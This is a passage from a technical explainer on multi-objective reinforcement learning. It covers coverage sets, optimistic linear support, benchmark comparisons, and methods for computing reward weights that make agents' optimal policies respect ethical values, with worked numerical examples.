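The procedure is provably correct because, for any fixed weights, picking the best vector from each set turns it into ordinary value iteration, which converges to the optimal policy. The designer can then change the weights without new training. The designer can also use the full set of optimal policies to calculate a safety weight at which every optimal policy respects a given value.

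Barrett and Narayanan tested the algorithm on a grid where an agent gathers two resources and risks attack on two enemy squares. With three objectives, six policies were each optimal for some weights, from one that avoids both enemies to one that walks through both.

Computation time rises steeply with the number of objectives. If each set contains n vectors, an update can take n^(2⌊d/2⌋) times as long as an ordinary one, where d is the number of objectives and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For ten vectors, this worst-case factor is 10,000 with five objectives and 100 million with eight. Barrett and Narayanan think the extra computation is unlikely to be an undue burden with five or fewer objectives, but their judgment depends on the sets staying small. Faster methods exist for two and three objectives.

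With two objectives, a program can also trace the coverage set exactly, one policy at a time. It starts with the optimal policy at s = 0 and calculates, for every alternative action in every state, how the weighted return would change if the agent took that action once and then followed the policy. Plotted against s, each change is a straight line. The policy stays optimal until one of these lines rises above zero, which marks the next critical weight. Usually only one state's action changes there, unless several lines cross zero at the same weight. With 100 states and four actions, each step compares 300 lines, whereas an exhaustive search would evaluate 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

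### Optimistic linear support

Most reinforcement learning problems are too large for these calculations, but the floor and ceiling can still guide an outer loop that trains one policy at a time. In *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé repeatedly split the weight space and searched further only in regions whose boundary points gave different policies. In a submarine task with ten optimal policies, one policy was best for a large part of the weight space and the others only for small parts, so evenly spaced weights would mostly find the same policy again.

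In the four-policy example, this search stops looking above s = 0.75 once it has found D at both 0.75 and 1. But it keeps halving the intervals around 2/7 and 6/11 and never reaches either value. Splitting a region also takes more runs as objectives are added, with one new weight vector for two objectives, five for three and 19 for four. The same formula gives 2,059 for eight.

Optimistic linear support calculates where the lines cross instead of closing in on the crossing. *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues, describes the algorithm. It first solves the problem with all the weight on one objective, for each objective in turn. It then finds the corner weights, where the best of the policies found so far changes, and solves the problem at the one with the largest gap between floor and ceiling. It repeats this until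 no corner weight could yield a better policy.

Checking only the corners is enough, by a theorem that the paper credits to Cheng (1988). Between neighbouring corners, the same known policy is best throughout, so the floor is a straight line. The true best return is convex, so its gap above the floor is largest at one of the two corners.

Here is the full run for the four policies, assuming that each solve returns an optimal policy:

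| Solve | Safety weight | Policy found | Most that an unknown policy could add at the remaining corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | Unknown |
| 2 | 1 | D | 4.44 at 4/9 |
| 3 | 4/9 | B | 0.71 at 2/7 and 0.91 at 6/11 |
| 4 | 6/11 | B or D (tied) | 0.71 at 2/7 |
| 5 | 2/7 | A or B (tied) | Nothing |

After two solves, the lines for A and D cross at s = 4/9, where both score 5.56. The best return is 10 at both s = 0 and s = 1, so the ceiling at 4/9 is also 10. Solving there finds B, which scores 6.67. The lines for B and D cross at s = 6/11, where both score 6.36. The ceiling at that weight is 7.27, on the line from 6.67 at s = 4/9 to 10 at s = 1, so the gap is 0.91. At s = 2/7, A and B both score 7.14 and the ceiling is 7.86, so the gap is 0.71.

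The last two solves produce no new policies, but they prove that one of A, B and D is optimal at every weight. A designer who stops after three solves has all three policies but doesn't know that the set is complete, only that the regret is at most 0.91 at any weight.

The method also finds policies that a grid can miss. Suppose the agent again has the fifth policy E = (4, 8.4), which is optimal only for s between 0.541 and 0.556. The fourth solve is at s = 6/11 (0.545), where E scores 6.40 and B and D each score 6.36, so the algorithm finds E, which the earlier grid of 51 runs missed. It then needs three more solves to check the remaining corners. With two objectives and n policies in the coverage set, the algorithm needs at most 2n − 1 solves in total if the solves at the two ends return undominated policies. However, a designer who stopped after three solves because a regret of 0.91 seemed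 small would still miss E.

With three or more objectives, the ceiling at a corner comes from solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The ceiling is the highest weighted return that any return vector could have at that corner without exceeding the known best return at any solved weight.

### When the solver is only approximate

Trained policies usually fall short of the optimum, which affects the ceiling more than the floor. The floor remains valid, apart from measurement error, because a trained policy earns its measured return. The ceiling depends on the best possible return at each solved weight, which may be higher than what training achieved.

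If the designer knows the largest possible shortfall, they can raise the ceiling to allow for it. Suppose training falls short by at most 0.2 in weighted return and happens to find the same policies as before. After three solves, the possible gains are 0.91 at 2/7 and 1.11 at 6/11. After all five, a possible gain of 0.2 remains at every weight. The designer can no longer rule out E, because its lead at 6/11 is less than 0.04, so training there might have returned B instead.

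Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If the solver always achieves at least 1 − ε times the optimal return, their algorithm stops after a finite number of solves, and for every weight its set contains a policy within the same factor of the optimum. On moderately sized maintenance-planning problems, it produced near-optimal sets within minutes, while the exact method took several hours. They also tested a method that samples weights from a probability distribution supplied by the designer, which did slightly better when the designer had some idea which weights were likely.

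Deep reinforcement learning, which represents policies or values with neural networks, provides no such limit on the shortfall. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore calculated the ceiling as if every earlier run had reached the optimum, and used it only as a heuristic for choosing the next weight. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the same algorithm to electricity networks, again with an assumed ceiling. In such applications, the coverage set may still be incomplete when there are no corner weights left to try.

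The designer can detect some failed runs without further training. The policy trained at a given weight should score at least as high at that weight as every other saved policy. Suppose a run at s = 0.6 returns policy B, which scores 6.2 at that weight, while saved policy D scores 6.8. The run then fell at least 0.6 short of the best achievable score, and the designer should repeat it with another seed before trusting the ceiling. This check cannot detect a shortfall that affects every saved policy.

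### How large the coverage set can grow

The number of solves depends on how many policies the coverage set contains. In the worst case described by Barrett and Narayanan, every deterministic policy is optimal for some weights. With ten states and four actions, that would be 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million.

Coverage sets are often much smaller than this. Suppose an agent passes through 20 rooms and chooses between two options in each, and no choice affects the other rooms. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, and all of them can be on the Pareto front. But with two objectives, the best option in each room changes at most once as s rises from 0 to 1. That makes at most 20 changes in total, so the coverage set needs at most 21 policies.

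With more objectives, each room divides the weight space along a flat boundary, and the coverage set needs one policy for every region between the boundaries. Twenty boundaries create at most C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, d − 1) regions for d objectives:

| Objectives | Most policies needed for 20 rooms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 211 |
| 5 | 6,196 |
| 8 | 137,980 |

There can be more policies when early choices affect later options. Optimistic linear support also has to check the corners where regions meet, which adds more solves. With five or more objectives, a designer usually has to stop early and accept some regret.

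A coverage set needs only one optimal policy for each weight, so it is smaller than the set of all policies that are optimal for at least one weight, which Hayes and colleagues call the convex hull. At s = 6/11, every random mixture of B and D is optimal, so the hull has infinitely many members if the agent may randomise, while the coverage set still has three.

### Reusing earlier policies

Another way to reduce total computation is to reduce the amount each new solve needs. Optimal policies for nearby weights often behave similarly, so Mossalam and colleagues started each run from the network trained at the nearest earlier weight. They compared copying the whole network with copying everything except the last layer, which they reset to random values to help training move away from the old policy.

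On a submarine task with ten treasures and two objectives, training from scratch gave the largest errors. Copying the whole network also caused problems when the old policy was already optimal for the new weights, but resetting the last layer reduced them. Reuse made little difference on a car-driving task with only two policies in its coverage set, because the first two solves use weights at opposite extremes and need very different behaviour.

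Successor features let an agent combine old policies without new training. They are the expected discounted totals of chosen features after the agent takes a given action and then follows a given policy. If the features are the objectives' rewards, the successor features are the return vector from that action onwards. Given new weights, generalised policy improvement uses the successor features to score every action in each state under every stored policy. The agent then takes the action with the highest score.

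Suppose an agent passes through two rooms. The first offers (6, 0) or (0, 5), and the second offers (4, 0) or (0, 7). The agent has stored one policy that always takes the task option, for a total of (10, 0), and one that always takes the safety option, for (0, 12). At s = 0.4 these score 6.0 and 4.8. In the first room, taking the task option and then following the safety policy would earn (6, 7), which scores 6.4. No other combination of an action and a stored policy scores as much, so the agent takes the task option. In the second room, the safety option scores 2.8 and the task option 2.4, so the agent takes the safety option. It earns (6, 7) in total, which is the best possible result for these weights and better than either stored policy achieves alone.

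When the successor features are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. It is not always optimal, because each score assumes that the agent follows a single stored policy from the next step onwards.

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) uses corner weights to decide which policies to store. In its submarine experiment, the trained policies alone did not form a complete coverage set until iteration 13. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) introduced a related algorithm, GPI-LS, which uses generalised policy improvement to choose the next corner weight. GPI-LS provably finds the full coverage set in finitely many iterations if each new policy is optimal, or close enough to optimal, for its weight, which deep reinforcement learning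 cannot guarantee.

A weight-conditioned network represents the policies for all weights in a single model. It receives the weights as an extra input along with the state, and training repeatedly samples new weights. After training, the designer can enter any weights and get a policy immediately. Only one training run is needed, however many weight vectors the designer tries, but that run may need a larger network and more time. The network can also do poorly at weights it rarely saw in training, and it provides no upper bound on performance that would reveal the problem.

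### How the methods compare on benchmarks

*UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lynch and Agapitos) combines conditioned networks with a rule for choosing weights. The method divides the weight space into 10 regions for two objectives or 36 for three and trains one conditioned policy for each region. At every stage, a group of linear models predicts how much each objective would improve with further training at each candidate weight. The algorithm adds a bonus where the models disagree and trains on the ten weights in each region with the highest predicted hypervolume. This applies the idea behind GP-UCB to progress during training instead of the result of a complete run.

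The researchers compared their method, UCB-MOPPO, with several others on simulated robots, using three seeds per task. GPI-LS was one of them. CAPQL is the conditioned network that Lu, Herman and Yu introduced in their paper on convexity. PGMORL is an evolutionary method that keeps an archive of good policies and selects the weights it expects to improve the archive most. The table gives expected utility, which is the weighted return of the best available policy averaged over weights:

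| Task | Objectives | UCB-MOPPO | Same networks, random weights | Same networks, fixed weights | GPI-LS | CAPQL | PGMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 218 | 208 | 211 | 214 | 179 | 123 |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 3,880 | 3,550 | 3,440 | 4,300 | 4,470 | 2,300 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 3,540 | 3,340 | 3,300 | 3,400 | 1,500 | 1,980 |
| Ant | 2 | 2,960 | 2,350 | 2,210 | 2,840 | 2,030 | 2,280 |
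| Hopper | 2 | 2,770 | 2,770 | 2,710 | 2,750 | 1,460 | 1,480 |
| Hopper | 3 | 3,200 | 3,280 | 2,900 | 2,140 | 1,520 | 1,700 |

Shi and colleagues' claim that UCB-MOPPO outperformed all the baselines except on HalfCheetah holds for hypervolume but not for expected utility. Random weights gave slightly higher expected utility on the three-objective Hopper, and a variant that ignored uncertainty did better on the two-objective version, scoring 2,840. The rule for choosing weights raised hypervolume by 6% to 65% over random weights, but its effect on expected utility ranged from a 2% loss to a 26% gain.

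Expected utility is more relevant than hypervolume to someone who will use the policies at many different weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* warns that a varied set of poor policies can have a high hypervolume even when its average weighted return is low.

Much of the difference between methods probably comes from the underlying learning algorithm and its settings. Even the version with fixed weights beat PGMORL on five of the six tasks. Shi and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so a specialist in PGMORL or CAPQL might have obtained better results with those methods. GPI-LS was the most competitive of the older methods, but it needed the most GPU time.

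The methods differ in how many policies they store. On the three-objective Hopper, PGMORL's archive grew to 4,023 policies, compared with 89 for GPI-LS and 108 for UCB-MOPPO. A larger archive takes more memory and makes it harder for people to choose a policy.

None of these benchmarks has more than three objectives. The experiments by Barrett and Narayanan and by Van Moffaert and colleagues also used at most three, and those by Mossalam and colleagues used only two. The results therefore provide little evidence about how these methods would work for a designer balancing eight or ten objectives, where the weight space is much larger.

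Covering all weights also misses deterministic policies in the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, such as C. A search can find these policies by setting a minimum for one objective and maximising another.

### Exploring once for all later weights

The methods so far reuse policies, but an agent can also reuse what it has learned about its environment. The weights affect which outcomes are desirable but not the transition probabilities, so an agent that has explored thoroughly could calculate a good policy for new weights without collecting more experience.

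The strongest theoretical result of this kind is very recent. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that knows M reward functions in advance but not the transition probabilities. They give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a policy within ε of the optimum for every one of the M rewards. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs is:

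states × actions × steps³ × ln M / ε²

Training separately for each of the M rewards would multiply the number of episodes by M instead of ln M. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 at every step. Chen and Zhang also prove that no algorithm can succeed with far fewer episodes as long as ln M is smaller than the number of states.

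M is the number of reward functions, not the number of objectives. Each weight vector on a grid defines one reward function, whose rewards stay between 0 and 1 because the weights sum to one. With a step of 0.1, two objectives give 11 reward functions and eight give 19,448. Training a separate policy for each would take 1,768 times as many runs with eight objectives as with two. Exploring for all of them at once takes only about four times as many episodes, because ln M rises from 2.4 to 9.9.

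For weights between the grid points, the loss can exceed ε by up to the grid's regret bound. With eight objectives, keeping that extra loss to a tenth of the range of returns took 62,891,499 grid points. This makes ln M equal to 18, which is 7.5 times its value for two objectives with the same guarantee. The experience needed to cover the weight space therefore grows only moderately as objectives are added.

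Before every learning episode, the algorithm calculates a value function for each of the M rewards, which is impractical when M is 63 million. For each reward, it returns a random mixture of all the candidate policies it produced for that reward during learning. This mixture is near-optimal on average, but it may not satisfy a requirement that applies to every episode.

The guarantee depends heavily on how much the agent knows while exploring. Chen and Zhang compare their result with earlier bounds, and the table applies three of them to an environment with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, using ε = 1 and the 66 weight vectors of a three-objective grid. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

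| What the agent knows while exploring | Formula for the number of episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All M rewards | states × actions × steps³ × ln M / ε² | 13 million |
| Only that M fixed rewards will follow | The same, plus states² × actions × steps⁴ × ln M / ε | 27 billion |
| Nothing about the rewards | states² × actions × steps³ / ε² | 320 million |

The extra term in the second row is a burn-in cost, which matters less as ε shrinks. Here it is so large that the agent would do better to ignore the rewards while exploring. Chen and Zhang's main improvement is to remove this term when the rewards are known.

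The first row applies to a designer who knows the objectives but not the weights, since any weights on the grid give a known reward. A designer who might add an objective later needs the third row's guarantee, which covers every possible reward. Even 13 million episodes is a lot for such a small environment, and none of these bounds applies directly to a robot with continuous states.

For larger problems, Chen and colleagues adapted a reward-free method that uses two neural networks. The first converts each combination of state and action into a list of numbers. Any reward function can then be reduced to a short code by multiplying each list by the reward received there and averaging the results. The second network predicts the value of each action from the state and the code. The code for a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the objectives' codes, so new weights need a small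 calculation and no training.

The original method did poorly on multi-objective tasks, probably because it didn't prioritise the states relevant to the given objectives. Chen and colleagues guided exploration with randomly chosen weights and computed each code from a small random batch of past experience. The random batches made the agent practise a wider range of related behaviour. They report better results than existing methods across standard benchmarks, including when training used only a few weight vectors. The evidence for this approach is experimental, so a designer still has to test each policy it produces.

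## Computing a weight that guarantees value-aligned behaviour

A designer who wants an agent to respect a value completely needs to know only the last critical weight, not a good policy for every weight. In the four-policy example, that weight is 1.2, and D, the safest policy, is the only optimal one for every λ above it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) showed how to calculate this weight and proved that it exists under one condition. Many earlier systems had added a weighted ethical reward to the task reward, but the researchers knew of none that guaranteed the agent would learn to behave ethically.

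### What counts as ethical behaviour

The ethical reward has a normative part, which penalises breaking a rule and is never positive, and an evaluative part, which rewards praiseworthy actions and is never negative. A policy is ethical if it earns the highest possible return on both parts at once. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest task return of all ethical policies. The ethical embedding problem is to find positive weights for which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal, which excludes weights that let any other policy tie with an ethical-optimal one.

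Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the definitions with the public civility game, in which rubbish blocks the agent's way. The agent receives 20 for being at its goal and −1 at every other step. Throwing the rubbish at the other agent costs 10 on the normative part, and putting it in the bin earns 10 on the evaluative part. Three policies are optimal for some ethical weight:

| Policy | Task | Normative | Evaluative | Optimal for ethical weights |
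|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The middle policy breaks no rule, but it is not ethical under the definition because the agent could have earned more praise. In effect, the definition turns an optional good deed into a requirement. A designer who considers the bin optional could choose a weight between 0.24 and 0.7, and the agent would keep almost four times as much task return.

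Because normative rewards are never positive, a policy's average normative reward can be zero only if the policy practically never breaks a rule. When full compliance is possible, a requirement on the average is therefore as strict as one on every episode. If chance events make some violations unavoidable, a large weight only minimises their average penalty.

### Why a large enough weight exists

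The theorem says that if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight on the ethical reward makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal. It assumes finitely many states and actions. The proof works by elimination:

1. An unethical policy earns less ethical return than an ethical one. Raising λ therefore costs it ground, and beyond some value of λ it scores lower, however good it is at the task.
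2. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of the unethical ones needs the largest λ to fall behind. Above that value, none of them can be optimal.
3. Some deterministic policy is always optimal, so it must be an ethical one. All ethical policies have the same ethical return, which leaves the task return to decide among them.

Policies that randomise do not create an exception, because an optimal one chooses only among actions that are themselves optimal.

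The normative and evaluative parts can share one weight because an ethical policy maximises both. Without such a policy, a shared weight can lead the agent to break a norm. Suppose the agent could reach the bin only by first hitting the other agent, with a normative penalty of 10 for the hit and an evaluative reward of 12 for reaching the bin. No policy would maximise both parts, so the theorem would not apply. With a large λ, the agent would hit the other agent, because 12 − 10 is greater than 0.

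The theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that no weighted sum expresses strict priority, because their proof concerns the ranking of all policies and the theorem concerns only which policies come first. At λ = 1.25, the four policies rank D, B, C, A, although strict priority for safety would put C ahead of B. If training fails to find D, it may therefore produce B, which is less safe than C.

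### The formula and the algorithm

To find the weight, the designer compares the ethical-optimal policy with every policy that earns less ethical return. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, give the rule as part of a proof. The ethical weight must satisfy:

λ > the largest value of (task return gained) / (ethical return lost)

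In the four-policy example, the comparison is with D = (2, 10):

| Policy | Task return gained | Safety return lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

The largest ratio is 1.2, so λ must exceed 1.2. Policy A has the largest gain on the task, but policy B determines the threshold because its gain per unit of safety lost is higher.

The 2021 algorithm takes three steps:

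1. Compute the policies that are optimal for some λ, using a restricted form of convex hull value iteration.
2. Pick out the policies with the highest ethical return.
3. Compare them with each remaining policy in every state, and set λ just above the largest ratio.

In the example, the first step returns A, B and D. Omitting C is harmless because the policy with the largest ratio is always optimal at the weight equal to that ratio.

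The first step takes nearly all the computation. If n policies are each optimal for some weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration. The designer needs no outer loop of training runs, but the environment must be small and its transition probabilities must be known.

In the civility game, the two ratios are (4.67 − 0.59)/12.4 = 0.33 and (2.27 − 0.59)/2.4 = 0.70. The researchers chose a weight of 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent learned to take the rubbish to the bin on the way to its goal.

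A designer who can solve the problem exactly for one weight at a time can find the threshold without computing the whole set. Once D is known, solving at λ = 0 gives A, whose ratio is 0.8. Solving at 0.8 gives B, whose ratio is 1.2. At 1.2 no policy scores higher than D, so the threshold is 1.2, found after four solves, including the one that found D. The search uses the same reasoning as the corner weights in optimistic linear support, but it checks only the corners on the way to the safest policy.

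### How thin the guarantee can be

At λ = 1.25, D scores 14.5 and B scores 14.25. The guarantee holds, but training that falls 2% short of the optimum could still produce B, which has half of D's safety return. The margin is smaller in the civility game, where at a weight of 0.71 the ethical policy scores 2.294 and the policy that ignores the bin scores 2.27, a difference of about 1%. Q-learning could separate the two policies on a small board, but a less exact algorithm might not.

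To allow for imperfect training, the designer can add the largest expected shortfall in weighted return to the top of each ratio:

| Shortfall | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Ratio for C | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

With a shortfall of 5, C sets the threshold even though it is never optimal. A designer who allows for error therefore can't consider only the policies from the algorithm's first step.

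The shortfall may also grow with the weight. If training reaches at least 90% of the best weighted return, λ must exceed 1.55. If it reaches only 70%, no weight is large enough, because C has 70% of D's safety return and a higher task return.

An overlooked policy can also break the guarantee. Suppose the agent again has the fifth policy E = (4, 8.4), with a ratio of 2/1.6 = 1.25. A designer who missed E and set λ = 1.22 would get E instead of D, since E scores 14.25 and D scores 14.2. The theorem also doesn't limit how large the required weight can be. A policy with returns of (3, 9.99) gains 1 on the task for a loss of 0.01 in safety, so it would raise the threshold to 100.

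Setting λ very high causes the opposite problem. Suppose another policy is as safe as D but has a task return of only 1. At λ = 1.4, D scores 16 and the other policy scores 15, a difference that training can detect. At λ = 1,000, the scores are 10,002 and 10,001, so an agent trained with that weight might be perfectly safe but bad at its task.

### Several values in order of importance

Most people hold more than one value and consider some more important than others. In the 2023 paper, the designer ranks any number of values, and the agent's task is one of them, called achievement, which may not come first. A policy is ethical if it earns the highest return on the top value, then the highest return on the second value among the policies that remain, and so on. In a finite environment, some policy always meets this definition, so the ranked version doesn't need the earlier condition that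 one policy maximises everything ethical at once.

The proof applies the ratio formula repeatedly. It combines the lower-ranked values into one reward, then finds a weight for the top value that outweighs this combined reward. The published proof omits the requirement that the weights for the lower values work among the policies that already maximise the top value, which matters in practice.

Suppose the ranking is safety, comfort, speed, and the policies are P = (10, 10, 0), Q = (10, 9, 5) and R = (0, 20, 0). Without safety, equal weights on comfort and speed correctly select R, which has the most comfort. Adding a large safety weight eliminates R, but Q then beats P by 14 points to 10 on comfort and speed, although P is equally safe and has more comfort. To select P, comfort must have more than five times the weight of speed. The theorem still holds, because the designer can apply the same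 argument to the remaining policies.

The algorithm avoids this problem by finding all the weights together. It computes the policies that are optimal for some positive weights, picks the ethical one, and solves a linear program. The program fixes the weight on achievement at 1 and requires the ethical policy's weighted return to exceed that of every other policy by at least a small margin. It minimises the ethical policy's weighted return within those limits, to keep the incentives small.

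The linear program checks these margins only in the states where an episode can start, whereas the 2021 method checks every state. So if a disturbance pushed the agent into a state it would not normally reach, its optimal behaviour from there might not be ethical.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must reach its destination without driving over bumps or hitting two pedestrians, who move partly at random. They ranked safety first, then comfort, then achievement. Fourteen policies were each optimal for some choice of weights. The ethical policy reached the destination with no penalties and a task return of 6. A policy optimised only for the task had a task return of 10, but returns of −20 and −7.5 on the other two values. The program gave weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and Q-learning with these weights found the ethical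 policy.

If the weights follow the order in which the paper lists its rewards, safety ranks first but has the smallest weight. This is possible because the car can avoid both safety and comfort penalties, so the two never compete at the optimum. The size of a weight therefore does not show a value's importance. These weights are also not necessarily the smallest that would work, because the ethical policy has returns of zero on safety and comfort. Its weighted return is 6 whatever their weights are, leaving nothing for the program to minimise.

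To measure the cost, the researchers used WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each value. With seven positions per dimension, the average times were:

| Values | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Going from four values to seven multiplies the running time by about 3,000 and the number of states by 343, so the work per state grows about ninefold. Almost every configuration with more than seven values took over ten hours. Once the program had computed the set of policies, choosing the ethical one and calculating the weights took about a hundredth of a second. A designer who changes the ranking has to repeat only these last two steps.

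The most recent version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, February 2026), reports that the car's ethical behaviour depends on how the designer orders the values. "Incentivising" is more accurate than "guaranteeing", the word used in the 2023 title, because weights determine which policy is best but not whether training finds it.

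### Several agents

When several agents share an environment, whether ethical behaviour is an agent's best choice can depend on what the others do. The same researchers extended the theorem to cases where each agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do and, among the ethical policies, is also best for the agent's own task. A large enough weight then makes this policy each agent's best choice regardless of what the others do. The method calculates a weight for each agent and applies the largest one to all of them.

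The test environment was the Ethical Gathering Game, in which agents collect apples and need a certain number to survive. They can put spare apples in a donation box or take apples out. The ethical reward is positive for donating a surplus and negative for taking apples without needing them. In one version with two agents, the less efficient agent needed an ethical weight of 2.6 and the other needed 1.6, so both received 2.6. The less efficient agent failed to survive in 60% of simulations without an ethical reward, but both agents always survived with it.

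In *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, Mayoral-Macau (2025) explains that the researchers had to shrink the game to a 3 × 4 grid because the exact method does not scale. The method also relies on algorithms that converge to the optimum, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee.

### Searching for the weight when exact calculation is impossible

*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) replaces the calculation with a short search for larger environments. The method first trains a reference policy with an algorithm that puts the ethical reward strictly ahead of the task reward, which gives a target for the ethical return. It then searches for the smallest weight with which ordinary training on the weighted sum of the two rewards comes close to that target.

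A binary search for the weight starts with an interval from 0, which is too low, to a value the designer believes is high enough. Each run trains a policy with the weight in the middle of the interval. If the policy is ethical enough, the search keeps the lower half, and otherwise it keeps the upper half. Starting from an interval of 0 to 10, six runs reduce the width to less than 0.2, while a grid with that spacing needs about 50 runs. One more run halves the width again.

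In the four-policy example, the six runs would use λ = 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625, 0.94 and 1.09. The first three produce D and the others produce B. Because the search looks for the smallest weight that works, it returns 1.25, where D leads by only 0.25.

One misleading run can also send the search in the wrong direction. If the run at 1.09 happened to produce D even though B is optimal there, the search would return 1.09, and agents trained later with that weight would probably learn B. A designer can reduce both risks by testing the final weight with several new seeds and then raising it by a margin.

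The researchers applied the method to a Gathering Game with five agents and more than 10⁶⁴ possible states, in which each agent sees only part of the board. An efficient agent has an 85% chance of picking up an apple and an inefficient one has a 15% chance. Each needs 40 apples to survive. The table shows how often the whole group survived:

| Group | Ethical weight found | No ethical reward | Reference policy | Policy trained with the weight |
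|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two efficient agents, three inefficient | 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Four efficient agents, one inefficient | 1.72 | 66% | 99% | 98% |

Each group required seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search. The search runs averaged 70 million steps each. For the final test, the agents learned independently with a different algorithm from the one used in the search. This is stronger evidence than testing with the same algorithm, because the method is meant for designers who do not control how others train their agents. Weights of 5 or more were excessive, since they reduced the agents' task returns and barely improved their ethical returns.

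Survival was not part of the ethical reward, so it served as a separate outer criterion. The test inside the search is less demanding. It only requires the five agents' total ethical return to be within 4 of the reference, so one agent's gain can offset another's loss. In the group with four efficient agents, the total hardly changed, from 29.05 under the reference policy to 29.25 after the final training, but the inefficient agent's task return fell from −7.9 to −18.1. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that the efficient agents had learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for the others.

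The approximation gives up most of the formal guarantees:

| | Exact method | Approximate method |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical policy used as the target | Provably the best | The best that training found |
| A large enough weight exists | Proved under the stated conditions | Assumed |
| Check on a weight | Comparison with every relevant policy | One training run, within a tolerance |
| Claim about the final weight | Every optimal policy is ethical | Agents trained with it behaved ethically in tests |

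The number of runs remains predictable only because the search adjusts a single weight. Several ranked values would need several weights, and halving one interval would not find them all. Mayoral-Macau lists alignment with several objectives as a long-term goal and plans to use optimistic linear support to speed up the search for a single weight.

### Writing the ethical reward

The theorem applies to the ethical reward as written, whether or not that reward describes good behaviour. A large weight gives mistakes in the reward the same priority as the parts that are right, and no weight protects against a harm that the designer left out. If the civility game let the agent take rubbish out of the bin and put it back, for example, each repetition would earn another 10 points, and the "ethical" policy might be to do this forever and never reach the goal.

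Deciding when to give a penalty can be difficult even if the rules are written down. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply these rules, a program must treat turning right as a form of proceeding, let the permission override the ban, and have a definition of "safe". Neufeld's "normative supervisor" translates the current state and the rules into a formal logic. A theorem prover then checks whether the rules forbid the agent's action, and the agent receives a penalty if they do.

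Neufeld tested this on a version of the game Pac-Man in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, although eating them scores points. The rules imposed this ban indirectly, by requiring Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and defining what that meant. Training on a weighted sum and training with strict priority for the rules led to the same optimal policy.

The paper also reports that the method works regardless of the size of the penalty. For a weighted sum, this can be true only if the designer recalculates the weight when the penalty changes. Scaling the penalty changes the critical weight, just as changing a reward's units does, so a penalty ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight.

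HAVA, a method from 2025, weights the agent's reward by its record of compliance instead of adding a weighted penalty. In a simplified version, the designer multiplies each policy's task return by the share of the maximum safety return it achieves. A then scores 0, B 4, C 2.8 and D 2. The agent can no longer gain by ignoring safety altogether, as A does, but it chooses B rather than the safest policy. A designer therefore needs to prove or test that such a multiplier produces full compliance before relying on it. The agent also needs to observe its compliance record, for the same reason that an agent with a per-episode limit needs its running totals.

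With several values, the designer must also justify the ranking. The 2023 paper acknowledges that ethicists consider the four main principles of bioethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) equally important at first sight, and that people rank them only for particular situations. A fixed ranking cannot change with the situation. In the car example, if the only route without bumps were ten times as long, the ethical policy would take it. A designer who finds this unreasonable needs a limit on discomfort instead of a strict ranking, but the embedding theorem does not provide a weight for enforcing such a limit.

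## Replacing weights with constraints

A designer can write a limit on discomfort directly into the training problem as a constraint. The designer chooses one return to maximise and sets a threshold for each of the others, and the training algorithm finds the weights. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. If V₀ is the expected task return, V₁, V₂, … are the other expected returns and c₁, c₂, … are their thresholds, the problem is:

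maximise V₀ subject to V₁ ≥ c₁, V₂ ≥ c₂, …

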